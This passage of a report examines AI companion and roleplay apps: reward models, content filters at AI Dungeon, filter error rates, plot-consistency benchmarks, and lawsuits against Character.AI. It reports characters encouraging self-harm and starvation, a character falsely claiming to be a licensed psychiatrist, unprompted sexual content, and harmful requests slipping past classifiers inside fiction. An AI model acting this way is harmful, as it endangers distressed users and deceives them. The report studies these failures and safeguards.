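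The rest is inference. If people stay longer when a scene becomes more intense, a reward model trained on their behaviour should learn to score intense replies higher. The app would then show such replies more often, including to people who never wanted them. But someone who came for a family drama may leave after an unexpected advance, and the system would then label the advance as a failure. Whether training rewards intensity depends on which reaction is more common in the data, where heavy users supply the most examples.

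Chai released the anonymised conversations, labels and models from its 2023 study, which could help to settle this. Researchers could generate several replies to each of a few thousand messages, rate how sexual or violent each reply is, and see whether the reward model prefers the more intense ones. In the simple model of intensity used earlier, a correlation of 0.3 between reward and intensity would make each reply about 0.31 standard deviations more intense, before the user had regenerated anything. If the correlation were zero, selecting replies by reward wouldn't be making the stories more intense.

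## What do content filters stop, miss and disturb?

Training can make Matthias less likely to threaten a guest but can't rule it out, so companies also use filters. A filter can be a list of forbidden words, a small classifier or another language model. Its effect on a story depends on how accurately it sorts text, when it runs, and what the service shows in place of a blocked message.

### Where a filter can act

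A filter on the user's input runs before the model writes anything. If it blocks the woman's message, she sees a warning or an error and the story stays where it was. The filter can't stop Matthias from turning violent in response to a harmless message, because the violence isn't in the text it checks.

A filter on the finished reply can replace it with text that doesn't fit the character. *HRGuard* (2026), a study of filters that detect manipulation in relationships, replaced each turn that a filter labelled unsafe with a fixed refusal. On a companion app, the woman might ask for a room and get a stock sentence that sounds nothing like Matthias. If the refusal stays in the conversation history, one mistaken block could also lead to more refusals, since Simhi and colleagues found that refusals tend to persist.

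AI Dungeon tries to avoid such interruptions. According to its *How does content moderation work?*, the software generates several possible responses to each action, so that it can deliver another if one fails the check. The player sees an error message only if they all fail. If there are four responses and each has an independent 20% chance of failing, all four fail 0.16% of the time. In a scene where each has a 90% chance, all four fail 66% of the time. A player could therefore go weeks without an error and then get several in one scene. The filter can also steer the story invisibly, because the player sees only responses that passed.

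Many services show a reply word by word as the model generates it, so a filter may block it after the user has read half. The service can cut the reply off there, which Character.AI users complained about, or remove all of it. In the forum thread *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, a user complained that removing replies broke creative writing and roleplay. Checking the full reply before showing it avoids both problems but makes the user wait. It also gives the filter more context, since "I'll murder" could begin a threat or a remark about eating a pie.

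A service can also send a flagged request to a different model. The user gets a reply and no warning, but the character's style or memory for details may suddenly change. AI Dungeon has used this method, along with several of the others, since its launch in 2019.

### Safe mode and euphemism

Sexual content was a problem for AI Dungeon from the start. Some players liked how fluently the game wrote it, while others complained that it came up unprompted, for example when they tried to travel by mounting a dragon. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that Walton acknowledged the problem within days of the launch and said the company was working on filters.

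Latitude then added an optional "safe mode", which removed suggestions containing certain words. Some players thought it improved the game's erotic writing, because the model now used more analogies and euphemisms. Their explanation is plausible, since a word list blocks explicit vocabulary but lets through a reply that describes the same event indirectly. In 2020, players also noticed Latitude testing a filter that replaced a word for sexual assault with "respect". Latitude soon dropped it.

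Players could turn safe mode off. A reporter for Utah Business did so in her first game, and her adventure about a princess rescuing her kingdom quickly became extremely graphic. Walton told her that the company wanted to help players avoid content they disliked, without policing their stories.

### The filter of April 2021

OpenAI required most of its customers to use its filters but had exempted Latitude. In spring 2021, OpenAI said a new monitoring system had shown that some players were entering text that led the game to generate sexual content involving minors. It told Latitude to act immediately. Latitude says in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it had become aware of such stories itself in early 2021 and raised the matter with OpenAI. Latitude agreed that the content should be banned. It says it had to choose between building its own filter very quickly and adopting OpenAI's,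 which would also have blocked sex between adults and ordinary fantasy violence.

Latitude switched on its own filter on 26 April without announcing it. Players began to see the message "The AI doesn't know what to say" and could not tell a blocked scene from a technical fault. The company explained the rule the next day, but players were already speculating about what else it might censor.

The filter made obvious mistakes. Players said they could not mention an "8-year-old laptop" without a warning. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* reports that the filter flagged one player's story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle just after the player swore. In another of that player's stories, the filter blocked a mother from hugging her children goodbye before work. Other players posted screenshots of content the filter should have caught but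 didn't.

Many players were angrier about privacy than about the false alarms. Latitude's staff reviewed flagged text from private stories, and if a flag seemed correct, they could look through the player's other stories. One player had been using the game to deal with their own experience of childhood abuse, so a false alarm could have exposed very personal writing to staff. The software also banned some players automatically, and Latitude later admitted that some of those bans were wrong. The game's rating on Google Play, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6.

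### Rerouting and today's settings

In August 2021, Latitude stopped manually reviewing private stories and, in an announcement quoted in Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, described a new arrangement with OpenAI. When a player's input triggered OpenAI's filter, Latitude would send the request to its own models instead of blocking it. Players could continue their stories, but Latitude warned that these replies would be slower. A single ambiguous word could now change which model wrote the next turn, and the player might notice only a delay and a change in the prose.

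Latitude has since changed its main AI provider and now calls its policy a "Walls Approach". The filter prevents the model from generating content that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. Players face no penalty in private AI Dungeon games if a reply triggers the filter, and Latitude says that staff don't read private stories unless a player gives permission.

Players also choose between three levels for what the model may write. Safe, the default, roughly corresponds to a PG film, Moderate to PG-13 and Mature to R. An outside company, Hive, scores each reply, and if the score doesn't meet the player's threshold, the game shows another reply or a notice. According to AI Dungeon, Latitude replaced the earlier safe mode because players sometimes had uncomfortable experiences even when it was on. A separate setting controls which published stories a player sees when browsing,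 since some people write explicit scenes but don't want to see other people's.

The company says players now rarely have trouble with its filters, but it gives no error rates. Under the current design, a false alarm at least no longer leads to a ban or to a stranger reading the story, which were the two worst consequences.

### Did players or the model introduce the content?

OpenAI's account in 2021 emphasised what players typed, but Latitude later said that many players weren't to blame. After players found unsafe text in Latitude's fine-tuning data, the company removed it and trained a new model. It then concluded that OpenAI's base model had also learned from unsafe text. The game kept generating forbidden content, and Latitude banned some players for passages they hadn't written.

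Each company had a reason to favor its own account. OpenAI's put the responsibility on players and Latitude, while Latitude's put some of it on OpenAI. Some independent evidence supports Latitude's account that some of this content appeared without anyone asking for it. Players had complained since the game's first months that the game sometimes brought minors into sexual scenes. The complaints don't show how often that happened, and OpenAI may also have been right that other players deliberately sought such content.

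In April 2021, a security flaw exposed players' stories. A player who found the flaw analysed 188,000 adventures and reported that 31% contained words suggesting explicit sex. The figure covers all sexual content, most of it presumably between adults, and doesn't separate the players' words from the model's. A Utah Business reporter wrote that most of the explicit material came from the model, though players might prompt it. But the model would write most of almost any kind of content in the game, because a player can type six words and receive a paragraph.

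Latitude's servers could have recorded who wrote each entry, but that wouldn't fully settle who started a scene, since a player can hint at something and leave the model to write it. Some filters also make authorship harder to check. *LLaVAShield* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama Guard 4 evaluates only the last speaker in the text it receives, so the researchers ran it twice on each conversation, once with the assistant's final reply removed.

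*AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) avoids part of the dispute by classifying a conversation as unsafe if the companion introduces a harmful topic, or if the user introduces it and the companion follows, reinforces or escalates it. This definition is sensible for judging the model, but when deciding whether to ban a player, it matters who introduced the topic.

### Why most flags can be wrong

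Even an accurate filter can be wrong most of the time it raises a flag, if forbidden content is rare. Suppose that users exchange a million messages with their characters and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, break the rules. A filter catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless messages. It makes 950 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so only about 9% of its flags are right. In general, if p is the share of messages that break the rules, s the share of those that the filter catches and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

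ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]

If a filter's false-alarm rate per message is f, a user who never breaks the rules has a 1 − (1 − f)¹⁰⁰ chance of at least one false alarm in a session of 100 messages. When f is 1%, that chance is about 63%.

| False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Harmless 100-message sessions with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% | 63% |
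| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 950 | 100 | 90% | 1% |

Cutting false alarms by 90% helps users far more than catching the last 5% of forbidden messages would. But a company can usually do this only by building a better filter or by raising the threshold for a flag, which lets more forbidden messages through. For the most serious content, it may reasonably accept many false alarms and limit the damage by offering another reply, which is much less disruptive than suspending an account.

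The last column assumes that false alarms are independent, and they probably aren't. The player whose character was a mother could hardly describe an ordinary morning without mentioning her children, while someone exploring an empty cave might never trigger the filter. If false alarms cluster like this, fewer than 63% of sessions have a false alarm, but the affected users get many.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common forbidden messages are. If 10% of messages broke the rules, about 91% of flags from the same filter, with its 1% false-alarm rate, would be correct. A test set with a lot of harmful text can therefore make a filter look much more reliable than it would be in an ordinary companion app.

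### Why fiction is hard to classify

A filter may flag the same words that make a villain convincing. If a character named Matthias tells a guest that he'll bury him behind the stables, the story depicts a threat without endorsing it. A reader can usually tell this from the scene, but a filter that checks only one message lacks that context. Checking a longer extract helps, though it still may not show whether the user chose a murder mystery or wanted a quiet supper scene.

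Ages are a particular problem for filters. A stated age may not refer to a person, as in "8-year-old laptop", and stories often imply a child's age without stating it. The only clue may be a remark about school two hundred messages earlier. If the filter no longer receives that remark, the current message may look like a scene between adults. The filter needs the whole story to get this right, but checking the whole story at every turn is slow and expensive.

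*GLiGuard* (2026) analyses the errors of a safety classifier on five test sets. The main cause of genuine false alarms was a suspicious word in a harmless context, and the main weakness in catching harmful requests was those set inside elaborate fiction. A developer could make a classifier flag more fiction to catch more of these requests, but storytellers would then get more false alarms. When a company tightens its rules because people look for ways around its filters, it also affects users who were only telling a story.

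Some apparent errors were disagreements about the labels. One test labelled a request for the driver's licence number of Frodo Baggins, the hero of *The Lord of the Rings*, as unsafe. The classifier let it through, which seems reasonable because Frodo is fictional.

Filters also enforce different rules. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) tested three filters on the same therapy dialogues. OpenAI's filter flagged 2% of the material as unsafe and Google's ShieldGemma flagged 1%, but Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags came from a category for specialised financial, medical or legal advice, which therapists naturally give. Each filter gave consistent results across five runs on the same conversation, so chance doesn't explain the gap. A companion company could change what its characters can discuss by switching filters, without changing the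 model.

Harm can also build up over many messages, none of which breaks a rule by itself. Matthias might ask where the woman has been, then sulk when she mentions a friend, then suggest that she doesn't need anyone else. *HRGuard* therefore uses two thresholds, 5 for the risk in one turn and 6 for accumulated risk. As an illustration, suppose a filter keeps 85% of the previous total at each turn and adds the new message's score. If every message scores 2, the totals are 2, 3.7, 5.1 and 6.4, so the filter acts at the fourth message even though no single message came close to 5. If every message scores 0.8, the total never exceeds 5.4, so the filter never acts.

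### Tests on companion conversations

Ren and colleagues tested 20 language models as judges of 2,123 Replika conversations that users had posted on Reddit. Each model assigned each conversation to one of eight kinds of harm or to "no harm". Accuracy ranged from 26% for a small Llama model to about 86% for GPT-4o. The models were better at recognising explicit content than manipulation, and they often labelled harmless conversations as harmful, with one model doing so for 417 of the 465 harmless conversations.

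The selection of conversations explains part of that 90% false-alarm rate. Ren and colleagues started with 43,851 conversations and kept mainly those that at least four of six screening models classified as unsafe. The harmless ones in the test were therefore unusually easy to mistake for harmful ones. The six screening models were also among the 20 judges, so the test included many of their own mistakes. Because 78% of the conversations were harmful, a judge that flagged everything would have been right about the presence of harm 78% of the time, but it would be useless for filtering ordinary chats.

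The labels used as correct answers are somewhat uncertain too. One person labelled the conversations, and the labels agreed only moderately with the models' most common answers. The annotator then revised the labels after consulting the models' answers. This probably removed some mistakes, but it may also have moved the labels closer to how the models classify harm.

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined longer conversations, using 1,300 combinations of user, companion and situation across 13 kinds of harm. Another model played the user and tried to provoke a specific harmful behaviour from each of ten models, which weren't told which behaviour was being tested. The share of conversations containing that behaviour rose from 9.8% with one turn to 19.7% with three, 25.1% with five and 28.1% with seven. In seven-turn conversations, the rate was 5.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 57.9%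 for Qwen3-32B.

In the seven-turn conversations that became unsafe, the first harmful reply came on turn one about 16% of the time, so a test that checks only the model's first reply would miss the other 84%. Turns two and three averaged 20% of first failures each, turns four and five 14%, and turns six and seven 8%. Longer conversations gave the model more chances to fail, so the rise in failures with length doesn't mean that each successive reply was more dangerous. Most of the first failures came in the first three turns. The simulated user applied pressure throughout, so these percentages don't estimate how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

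The researchers then used these failures to train a filter called CompanionGuard. They trained it on two versions of each unsafe conversation, one ending with the first harmful reply and one ending just before it, so that it could learn where the conversation became harmful. They scored filters with macro-F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and gives every category equal weight. CompanionGuard scored 68.3 out of 100, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, given a matching policy, scored 37.4. Existing filters had particular trouble with disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity.

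Specialised training seems to help, but a score of 68.3 still means many errors. CompanionGuard was trained on artificial conversations in which someone was trying to provoke harm, so it may not do as well on real ones. Infidelity is hard for any filter to classify, because an affair between Matthias and the miller could be a betrayal of the user or part of the plot.

### When the company changes the rules

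A user who has learned what a filter allows can still lose a familiar character when the company changes the filter. In February 2023, Replika abruptly stopped its companions from engaging in erotic roleplay, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. The change also affected adult subscribers in other countries. Companions that had been affectionate for months now turned their users down, which some users experienced as romantic rejection. Others said the company had "lobotomised" their companions.

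The Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026) reports on a study of these reactions by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They compared the Replika change with OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025, which many ChatGPT users found colder than the model it replaced. They collected 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Users of both wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else.

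Infobae's *Por qué las actualizaciones de chatbots emocionales pueden tener impacto* (2026) reports that a language model classified the posts and two of the researchers checked 350 by hand. Negative posts about Replika were elevated on 29 of the 30 days after the change. Among posts that expressed this kind of loss, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also used mental health terms, such as "depressed". The researchers measured language and made no clinical assessments.

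The figures describe posts, not people. Someone who loses a companion may write ten posts that week while a contented user writes none, so the rise from 13% to 38% doesn't mean that another quarter of Replika's users became unhappy. El Cronista's *¿Se puede extrañar a una inteligencia artificial?* gives an effect size for sadness of 2.67 for Replika and 1.41 for ChatGPT, where 1 means a change as large as the usual spread of the data. These values are probably so high because they come from daily averages, which vary much less than individual posts.

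Replika users may have reacted more strongly because the app is built around intimate relationships. But OpenAI replaced a model and had announced the change in advance, while Replika removed a particular activity without advance notice. With only two cases, we can't tell how much each difference mattered.

The team also ran seven surveys with 1,452 participants. In the main one, Replika users expected to grieve the loss of their companion more than that of a car, a favourite app or any other inanimate object in the comparison. People often predict their own feelings badly, so the Reddit posts are the better evidence of what happens after a real change.

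Some users worry about such changes before they occur. Researchers at the universities of Surrey and Cardiff analysed 1,131 Replika forum posts and surveyed 610 American adults who had used companion apps. Tribuna do Paraná's *Usuários de IA criam laços emocionais e temem perder companheiros "imaginários"* reports that people who thought the company had more control over their companion felt more vulnerable in the relationship. The survey doesn't show that this belief causes the vulnerability, since anxious people may pay more attention to the company's power.

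Companies can soften a change by announcing it or keeping the old version available. Landes reports in *People Are Falling in Love With AI Chatbots* that Replika later gave some users who had joined before 1 February 2023 limited access to earlier models. But in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) found that no platform had deliberately designed how relationships with chatbots should end, whether through an update, a safety measure or a shutdown.

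If the company doesn't announce a new rule, a user can't easily tell its effects from persona drift. Comparing experiences with other users helps, which may be one reason people take these complaints to Reddit. If Matthias turns cold with thousands of users on the same day, the company has probably changed something, but if it happens only with the woman, the cause is more likely to be in their conversation.

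## Can an AI narrator keep to a plot while the player does as they please?

The narrator of an interactive story must respond sensibly to whatever the player does while keeping to the facts and plot that the author set down. Filters don't enforce either requirement, so a reply can pass every filter and still contradict the story.

Suppose an author writes a mystery set at Matthias's inn. Only Matthias knows where a woman's missing brother went, and he is supposed to tell her on the third night. On the first evening, the player types "I push Matthias down the well." If the narrator lets him drown, the plot loses its only witness. If he climbs out unhurt, or everyone sits down to supper as if nothing had happened, the plot survives but the player's action has no effect. A good human narrator might let him drown and have the woman find a letter from her brother in the lining of Matthias's coat.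 To do this, the narrator has to know what Matthias was meant to contribute to the plot and find another way to supply it.

### A hundred films and a difficult player

Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, tested how well models manage both duties. They turned 100 film synopses into interactive stories and gave the player a character in each. Each story has about 17 starting facts, about 15 plot steps and about 12 commitments, which are rules for how the plot may develop. Some commitments must stay true for part of the story, for example that the player remains undercover until someone exposes them. Others require one event to happen before another, or set a goal that the player must reach, such as obtaining the evidence.

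Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash simulated a difficult player, who might accuse someone too early, try to skip ahead or attempt something absurd. Its input included only what a real player would see. The same model, with different instructions, checked each of the narrator's replies for contradicted facts, broken commitments and failures to respond to the player. The narrator could block an action if it acknowledged the attempt and explained the outcome. A run ended when a second check confirmed a conflict, when the player had reached every goal, or after 100 turns.

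| Narrator | Average turns | Plot covered | Contradicted a fact | Broke a commitment | Failed to respond to the player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 9.9% | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.8 | 10.6% | 64% | 32% | 11% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.8 | 13.2% | 68% | 33% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 15.4% | 55% | 32% | 23% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7.9 | 12.1% | 65% | 47% | 12% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.9 | 10.3% | 66% | 54% | 11% |

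The last three columns give the share of runs with each kind of conflict, and one reply can have more than one kind. Contradicted facts were the most common failure for every model. In a story based on *Alien*, the captain was on the bridge, but the narrator put him in a doorway without explaining how he got there. In one based on *Casino Royale*, the player pointed out two suspects to security, and the narrator wrote that both had vanished.

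The narrator received the current facts and the commitments on every turn, so a full context window can't explain these errors. Its instructions ranked advancing the plot above obeying the player, which may have caused some of its failures to respond. The choice of films may also have added to the errors. In the *Raiders of the Lost Ark* story, the narrator used Indiana Jones's famous line about snakes too early, probably because the model knew it from training, which would not be a problem with an original story.

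### Small errors over many turns

Only 42% of GPT-5.2's runs were still free of conflict after 20 turns. This sounds worse than its performance on a single turn. If the risk were the same on every turn, it would be

1 − 0.42^(1/20) ≈ 4.2%

so about 96% of its replies would be acceptable. At that rate the average run would last about 23 turns, but the actual average was 33, so the risk must have varied between stories or between stages of a story. Just 3.5% of all 600 runs reached the 100-turn limit.

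The benchmark is strict because a real player might not notice that the captain had moved, or might mention it and carry on. But a narrator can also avoid conflict more easily if little happens. In the *Iron Man* story, GPT-5.2 lasted 73 turns and reached only one of the 13 plot steps. A person narrating the same story for the difficult player reached all 13 steps and every goal in 19 turns. The task is therefore possible, though this result comes from one film, and the models in the table are no longer the newest.

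The difficult player caused only some of the failures. Ma and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini a cooperative player, who followed the story, and used a different model to check both sets of runs. With the cooperative player, the average run grew from 22 to 46 turns, and 19 runs out of 100 reached the limit, up from three. The share of runs that ended with a contradicted fact barely changed, from 60% to 56%, but because the runs were about twice as long, these contradictions were less than half as frequent per turn. An ordinary player would probably see fewer errors than the main results suggest, but would still see some in a long game.

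Giving GPT-4o-mini a system for summarising earlier events reduced the share of runs in which it broke commitments from 26% to 4%, but raised the share in which it failed to respond to the player from 13% to 38%. The researchers suggest that the summaries lost the details of what the player had done. For example, a summary might include the fact that Matthias must reveal his secret but omit that he is in the well.

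### When the story is about the user

In *NARRA-Gym for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents*, a user describes something that is troubling them, and the model invents a setting, characters and plot in response. The narrator therefore has no author's plot to follow, but it has to keep its own story consistent while fitting the user's emotional needs.

The researchers wrote eight simulated users and had nine models each create a complete story for every user. Three language models, in some cases the same ones that created the stories, scored each story from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities. One was empathy, defined as recognising the user's emotional needs and responding with suitable warmth and restraint. Average scores ranged from 2.46 to 3.88 for empathy and from 2.62 to 4.04 for coherence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest on both. The scores covered each session as a whole, so they don't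 show whether quality fell as the story went on.

On a closer reading, three of Sonnet's eight stories had factual inconsistencies, and six missed what the user was resisting. Mei, a doctoral student, froze whenever she opened her dissertation draft and hated herself afterwards, but her story soon treated the shame as a practical problem. Sara, an exhausted new mother, was the hardest user for the models on average, but Sonnet did best with her because it mostly let her stay angry without rushing to console her.

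These judgements of emotional fit are shaky. For both Mei's story and a grieving father's, the judges' scores for the user's experience differed by four points, the largest gap the scale allows. Sonnet was also one of the judges. Twelve people who tried the system with their own experiences also ranked Sonnet first, but they disagreed with the judges about the models in the middle. Their rankings support Sonnet's first place, though they give reason to distrust small differences between the other models.

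### Rules and a map of possible stories

An author can reduce the narrator's freedom by writing rules for particular situations. *ELSEWISE* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which each rule pairs a condition with an effect, both in ordinary language, such as "If Matthias dies, the woman finds a letter about her brother." After every round, the software checks the conditions against the story so far, and the narrator steers towards the effect of any rule whose condition is met.

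This rule would keep the plot intact without saving Matthias, but other rules take away more of the player's freedom. In the paper's worked example, an author wants a duckling to stand up to a bullying goose, but finds that some players would leave for another pond. She adds a rule that a duckling who tries to leave will realise it has to stay. Players can then no longer avoid the confrontation, even if they think leaving is the sensible choice.

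Authors can only write rules for problems they foresee, so Elsewise also shows them what might happen. Simulated players play through the story, and the author chooses something to track, such as how much the woman trusts Matthias. A language model labels each round as, say, low, medium or high. The software then groups rounds that have the same value at the same point in different playthroughs, and draws lines between the groups to show how each story moved. The result looks like the branching diagram of a conventional game, but it is made from stories that have already been played.

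Twelve people each wrote one story with this display and another with an ordinary playtesting panel. On a seven-point scale, their median confidence in anticipating the stories was 6 with the display and 3.5 without it. Their sense of control was also higher with the display (6 versus 4), though this difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052). Their median rating of the player's freedom was 4 in both cases.

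Both versions used the same kind of rules, so the study tested the display, not how well the rules work. No real players took part, and each simulated playthrough lasted only five rounds. An author might feel in control after watching Matthias act as intended for fifty rounds across these short playthroughs, but the narrator could still contradict itself in round twenty of a longer one.

### Letting the game decide what is possible

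Conventional game software can also check an action before it takes effect. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes IF:CARGO, a game in which players write rules in ordinary language. A model translates each rule into a limited set of commands, and the game engine validates the commands before carrying them out.

With a similar design, the inn's software could record that Matthias is dead and reject any command for him to serve supper. A player couldn't bring him back by claiming he had only pretended to die. But the player can do only what the commands allow. If the author provided commands for moving, talking and fighting, a player who wants to teach the horses to sing will get a refusal or a poor approximation. The model may also misunderstand the player and choose a valid command they didn't intend.

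Luo and colleagues conclude that researchers have tested AI much more thoroughly at playing games with fixed limits than at adapting a game over a long period of play. Validation of this kind should protect the recorded facts, but it does not ensure that players will enjoy the result for forty hours.

### Authored scenes with generated branches

A third approach writes the main scenes in advance and generates new ones only when the player departs from them. Sun, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Self-Evolving Narrative Systems*, built such a system around an escape from a prison island in the game *Divinity: Original Sin 2*. It converts the player's input and each prepared scene into lists of numbers, **p** and **n**, that represent their meaning, and measures how similar they are:

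S = (**p** · **n**) / (‖**p**‖ ‖**n**‖)

If the best match scores at least 0.70, the system moves to that prepared scene. Between 0.40 and 0.70, it generates a new scene that takes account of the setting, the characters and any unresolved parts of the story. Below 0.40, the player can keep exploring, but the plot does not advance. The most unexpected actions are therefore the least likely to move the story on. Similarity is also a crude measure of the player's intention, because a refusal and a postponement can score alike.

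Twelve participants compared this system with one that generated each scene in a single step, without the prepared structure. On a five-point scale, the structured version scored 0.5 higher for coherence and for character consistency, and 0.2 lower for the player's influence on the story. Nine participants complained about memory failures in the unstructured version, and two did in the structured one. In the unstructured version, one player killed an enemy and then typed "he didn't die, just injured", and a companion character believed it. But four participants felt that their choices made no difference in the structured version, compared with one in the unstructured version, and one said the structured version's story always returned to the same ending.

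A second test used players' feedback to revise the system's prompts. The average score for influence rose from 3.3 to 3.5, and the number of participants who complained about meaningless choices fell from eight to two. However, only four of the same twelve people had made that complaint about the unrevised system in the first test, so the counts are a rough guide. The gain in coherence is plausible and the loss of freedom looks small, but a trial with twelve people and one story can't establish the size of either.

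### Broken plots and unwanted content

These experiments measured contradictions, missed plot points, ratings of quality and authors' confidence. None counted how often a story became sexual, violent or hostile against the player's wishes. The methods may reduce broken plots, but there is no direct evidence that they reduce unwanted content. The stakes in a scene can rise every turn without any inconsistency, and a check for contradictions will miss a character's gradual change of manner unless it conflicts with a recorded fact.

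The same tools could be used for this. An author could add a commitment that nobody at the inn comes to serious harm, so that a sudden stabbing would be a plot error. The narrator might still break it, since the models in the benchmark broke commitments in 24% to 54% of runs. Prepared scenes are safer because the author can read them before anyone plays, though scenes generated during play could still be surprising. If the author tracked how violent each round was, the Elsewise display could show where the violence starts. To test whether a set of rules reduces violence and improves consistency, the author could run the same story with and without the rules and rate every reply on both measures.

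Keeping to the plot can produce content that the player doesn't want. For example, the author may have planned for Matthias to murder the miller on the third night, but the player spends two evenings reconciling them. A narrator that always follows the plan will still write the murder.

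## What have lawsuits and regulators established, and who is held responsible?

If the character Matthias threatens a guest, another user wrote the character, the woman typed the message he answered, and one or more companies supplied the model, the instructions and the filter. Families and state governments in the US have gone to court over who should be held responsible for replies like this.

Most of what these cases have made public is allegation, meaning a plaintiff's unproven account of what happened. Some cases have ended in settlements, which close a dispute without a trial to decide whether the allegations are true, and official findings are rarer.

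### The Setzer case

In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her argument that her son's Character.AI conversations amounted to grooming and sexual abuse and caused his death. According to *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), the lawsuit alleged that he felt he had fallen in love with a character named after Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and that the company neither told his mother nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

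Character.AI and Google settled the case in January 2026. Early that year they also agreed to settle suits by families in other states, including Colorado, Texas and New York. In October, a Reuters report published by CNA, *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*, described Character.AI's settlements with five families as preliminary.

The settlement doesn't show whether the character's replies contributed to the boy's death. Character.AI may have expected to lose, or wanted to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial. At trial, the court could have examined the boy's full conversations alongside the company's records of how it trained and filtered the model.

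### Kentucky's quoted chats

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued the company and its two founders on 8 January 2026. His *Complaint* does not name Google, the users or the characters' creators as defendants. *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), written by two defence lawyers, calls the suit the first state action against an AI chatbot.

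Coleman alleges that the company presented Character.AI as safe for minors while knowing that harmful, explicit and manipulative conversations with them were widespread, according to *Kentucky Enforcement Action Against Character .AI*, a summary by the law firm Kilpatrick. A company spokesperson replied that the company had invested significantly in safety for younger users, WKMS reported in *Kentucky AG's lawsuit says AI company 'preys' on youth* (2026).

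Many details stayed blacked out until 7 October 2026, when Coleman filed an unredacted version. Reuters described it in a report that The Straits Times published as *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges*. Kentucky dates all the quoted chats to 2025. In one, a character insulted a user's appearance and recommended dangerous dieting. In another, a character encouraged someone who was considering self-harm.

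Reuters cautions that the circumstances of these chats are unclear. The filing doesn't give every user's age, though Kentucky alleges that at least some were children. A user might have been a teenager in distress or an adult testing a character built to be cruel, and the cause of the reply could be quite different in each case. Encouraging a distressed person to hurt themselves is dangerous whatever the cause. To work out why a character wrote such a reply, an investigator would need the character's description, the earlier messages, and a record of any replies the user had regenerated.

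Kentucky also quotes a March 2025 email in which a user told Character.AI's help centre that a character had become aggressive and urged them to end their life. If the email is genuine, the company had at least one warning of this kind, though one email can't show how often it happened.

### Investigators and test accounts

Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 over characters that claimed to be licensed doctors. One character, Emilie, told a state investigator that she was a psychiatrist licensed in Pennsylvania. When asked whether she could assess someone for antidepressants, she answered, "Well technically, I could", according to Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that the character also allegedly gave a fake licence number.

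Because the state's own investigator took part in this exchange, its source is clearer than that of Kentucky's chats. The exchange also looks less like drift. If Emilie's description called her a psychiatrist, the model was staying in character, and a licence number is the sort of detail models invent to make a role convincing.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has made broader claims. According to UA.News' *40 US state attorneys general demand data protections from Character.AI*, her office said investigations had uncovered "extremely serious dangers", including sexual and violent content, weak age checks and misleading claims about safety. In one example from James, reported by the Czech broadcaster ČT24, an account registered to a 14-year-old gained access to sexual roleplay and instructions for making weapons. Like a single complaint, this example can show that the safeguards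 failed once, but not how often they fail. James's claims carry some weight because they come from an official investigation, but they are not a court's findings.

eSafety, the Australian regulator, has published actual findings. It sent formal notices to four companion services and found "serious gaps in basic safeguards for children" during the period it examined. It found that the providers relied on app store ratings. These findings concern the services' protections, so they don't explain why a model wrote a particular reply.

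### Character.AI's restrictions and bankruptcy

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for minors. A week earlier, a journalist had published a story about characters that implied they were real people, among them a "doctor" and a "therapist". The Spark, a newsletter from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, credits the story with the change. The company cited recent reports and regulators' concerns, and it was already facing lawsuits, so the story was probably one of several causes.

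The restriction limits who can chat but does not change the model that adults use. It also depends on knowing users' ages. Kentucky alleges that until late 2025 the company relied on the ages users declared, and that its newer checks are still easy to bypass.

On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection. It had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month, and blamed the cost of computing power and AI specialists as well as its legal expenses. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's technology, subject to the court's approval and any higher offers. Character.AI expected to complete a sale by late November or early December, and said it would close the platform if nobody made a workable offer to keep it running.

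According to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*, Character.AI hopes to resolve all the claims against it, including the states' investigations and the private lawsuits, through the bankruptcy. This might compensate families without a trial over what caused the harm.

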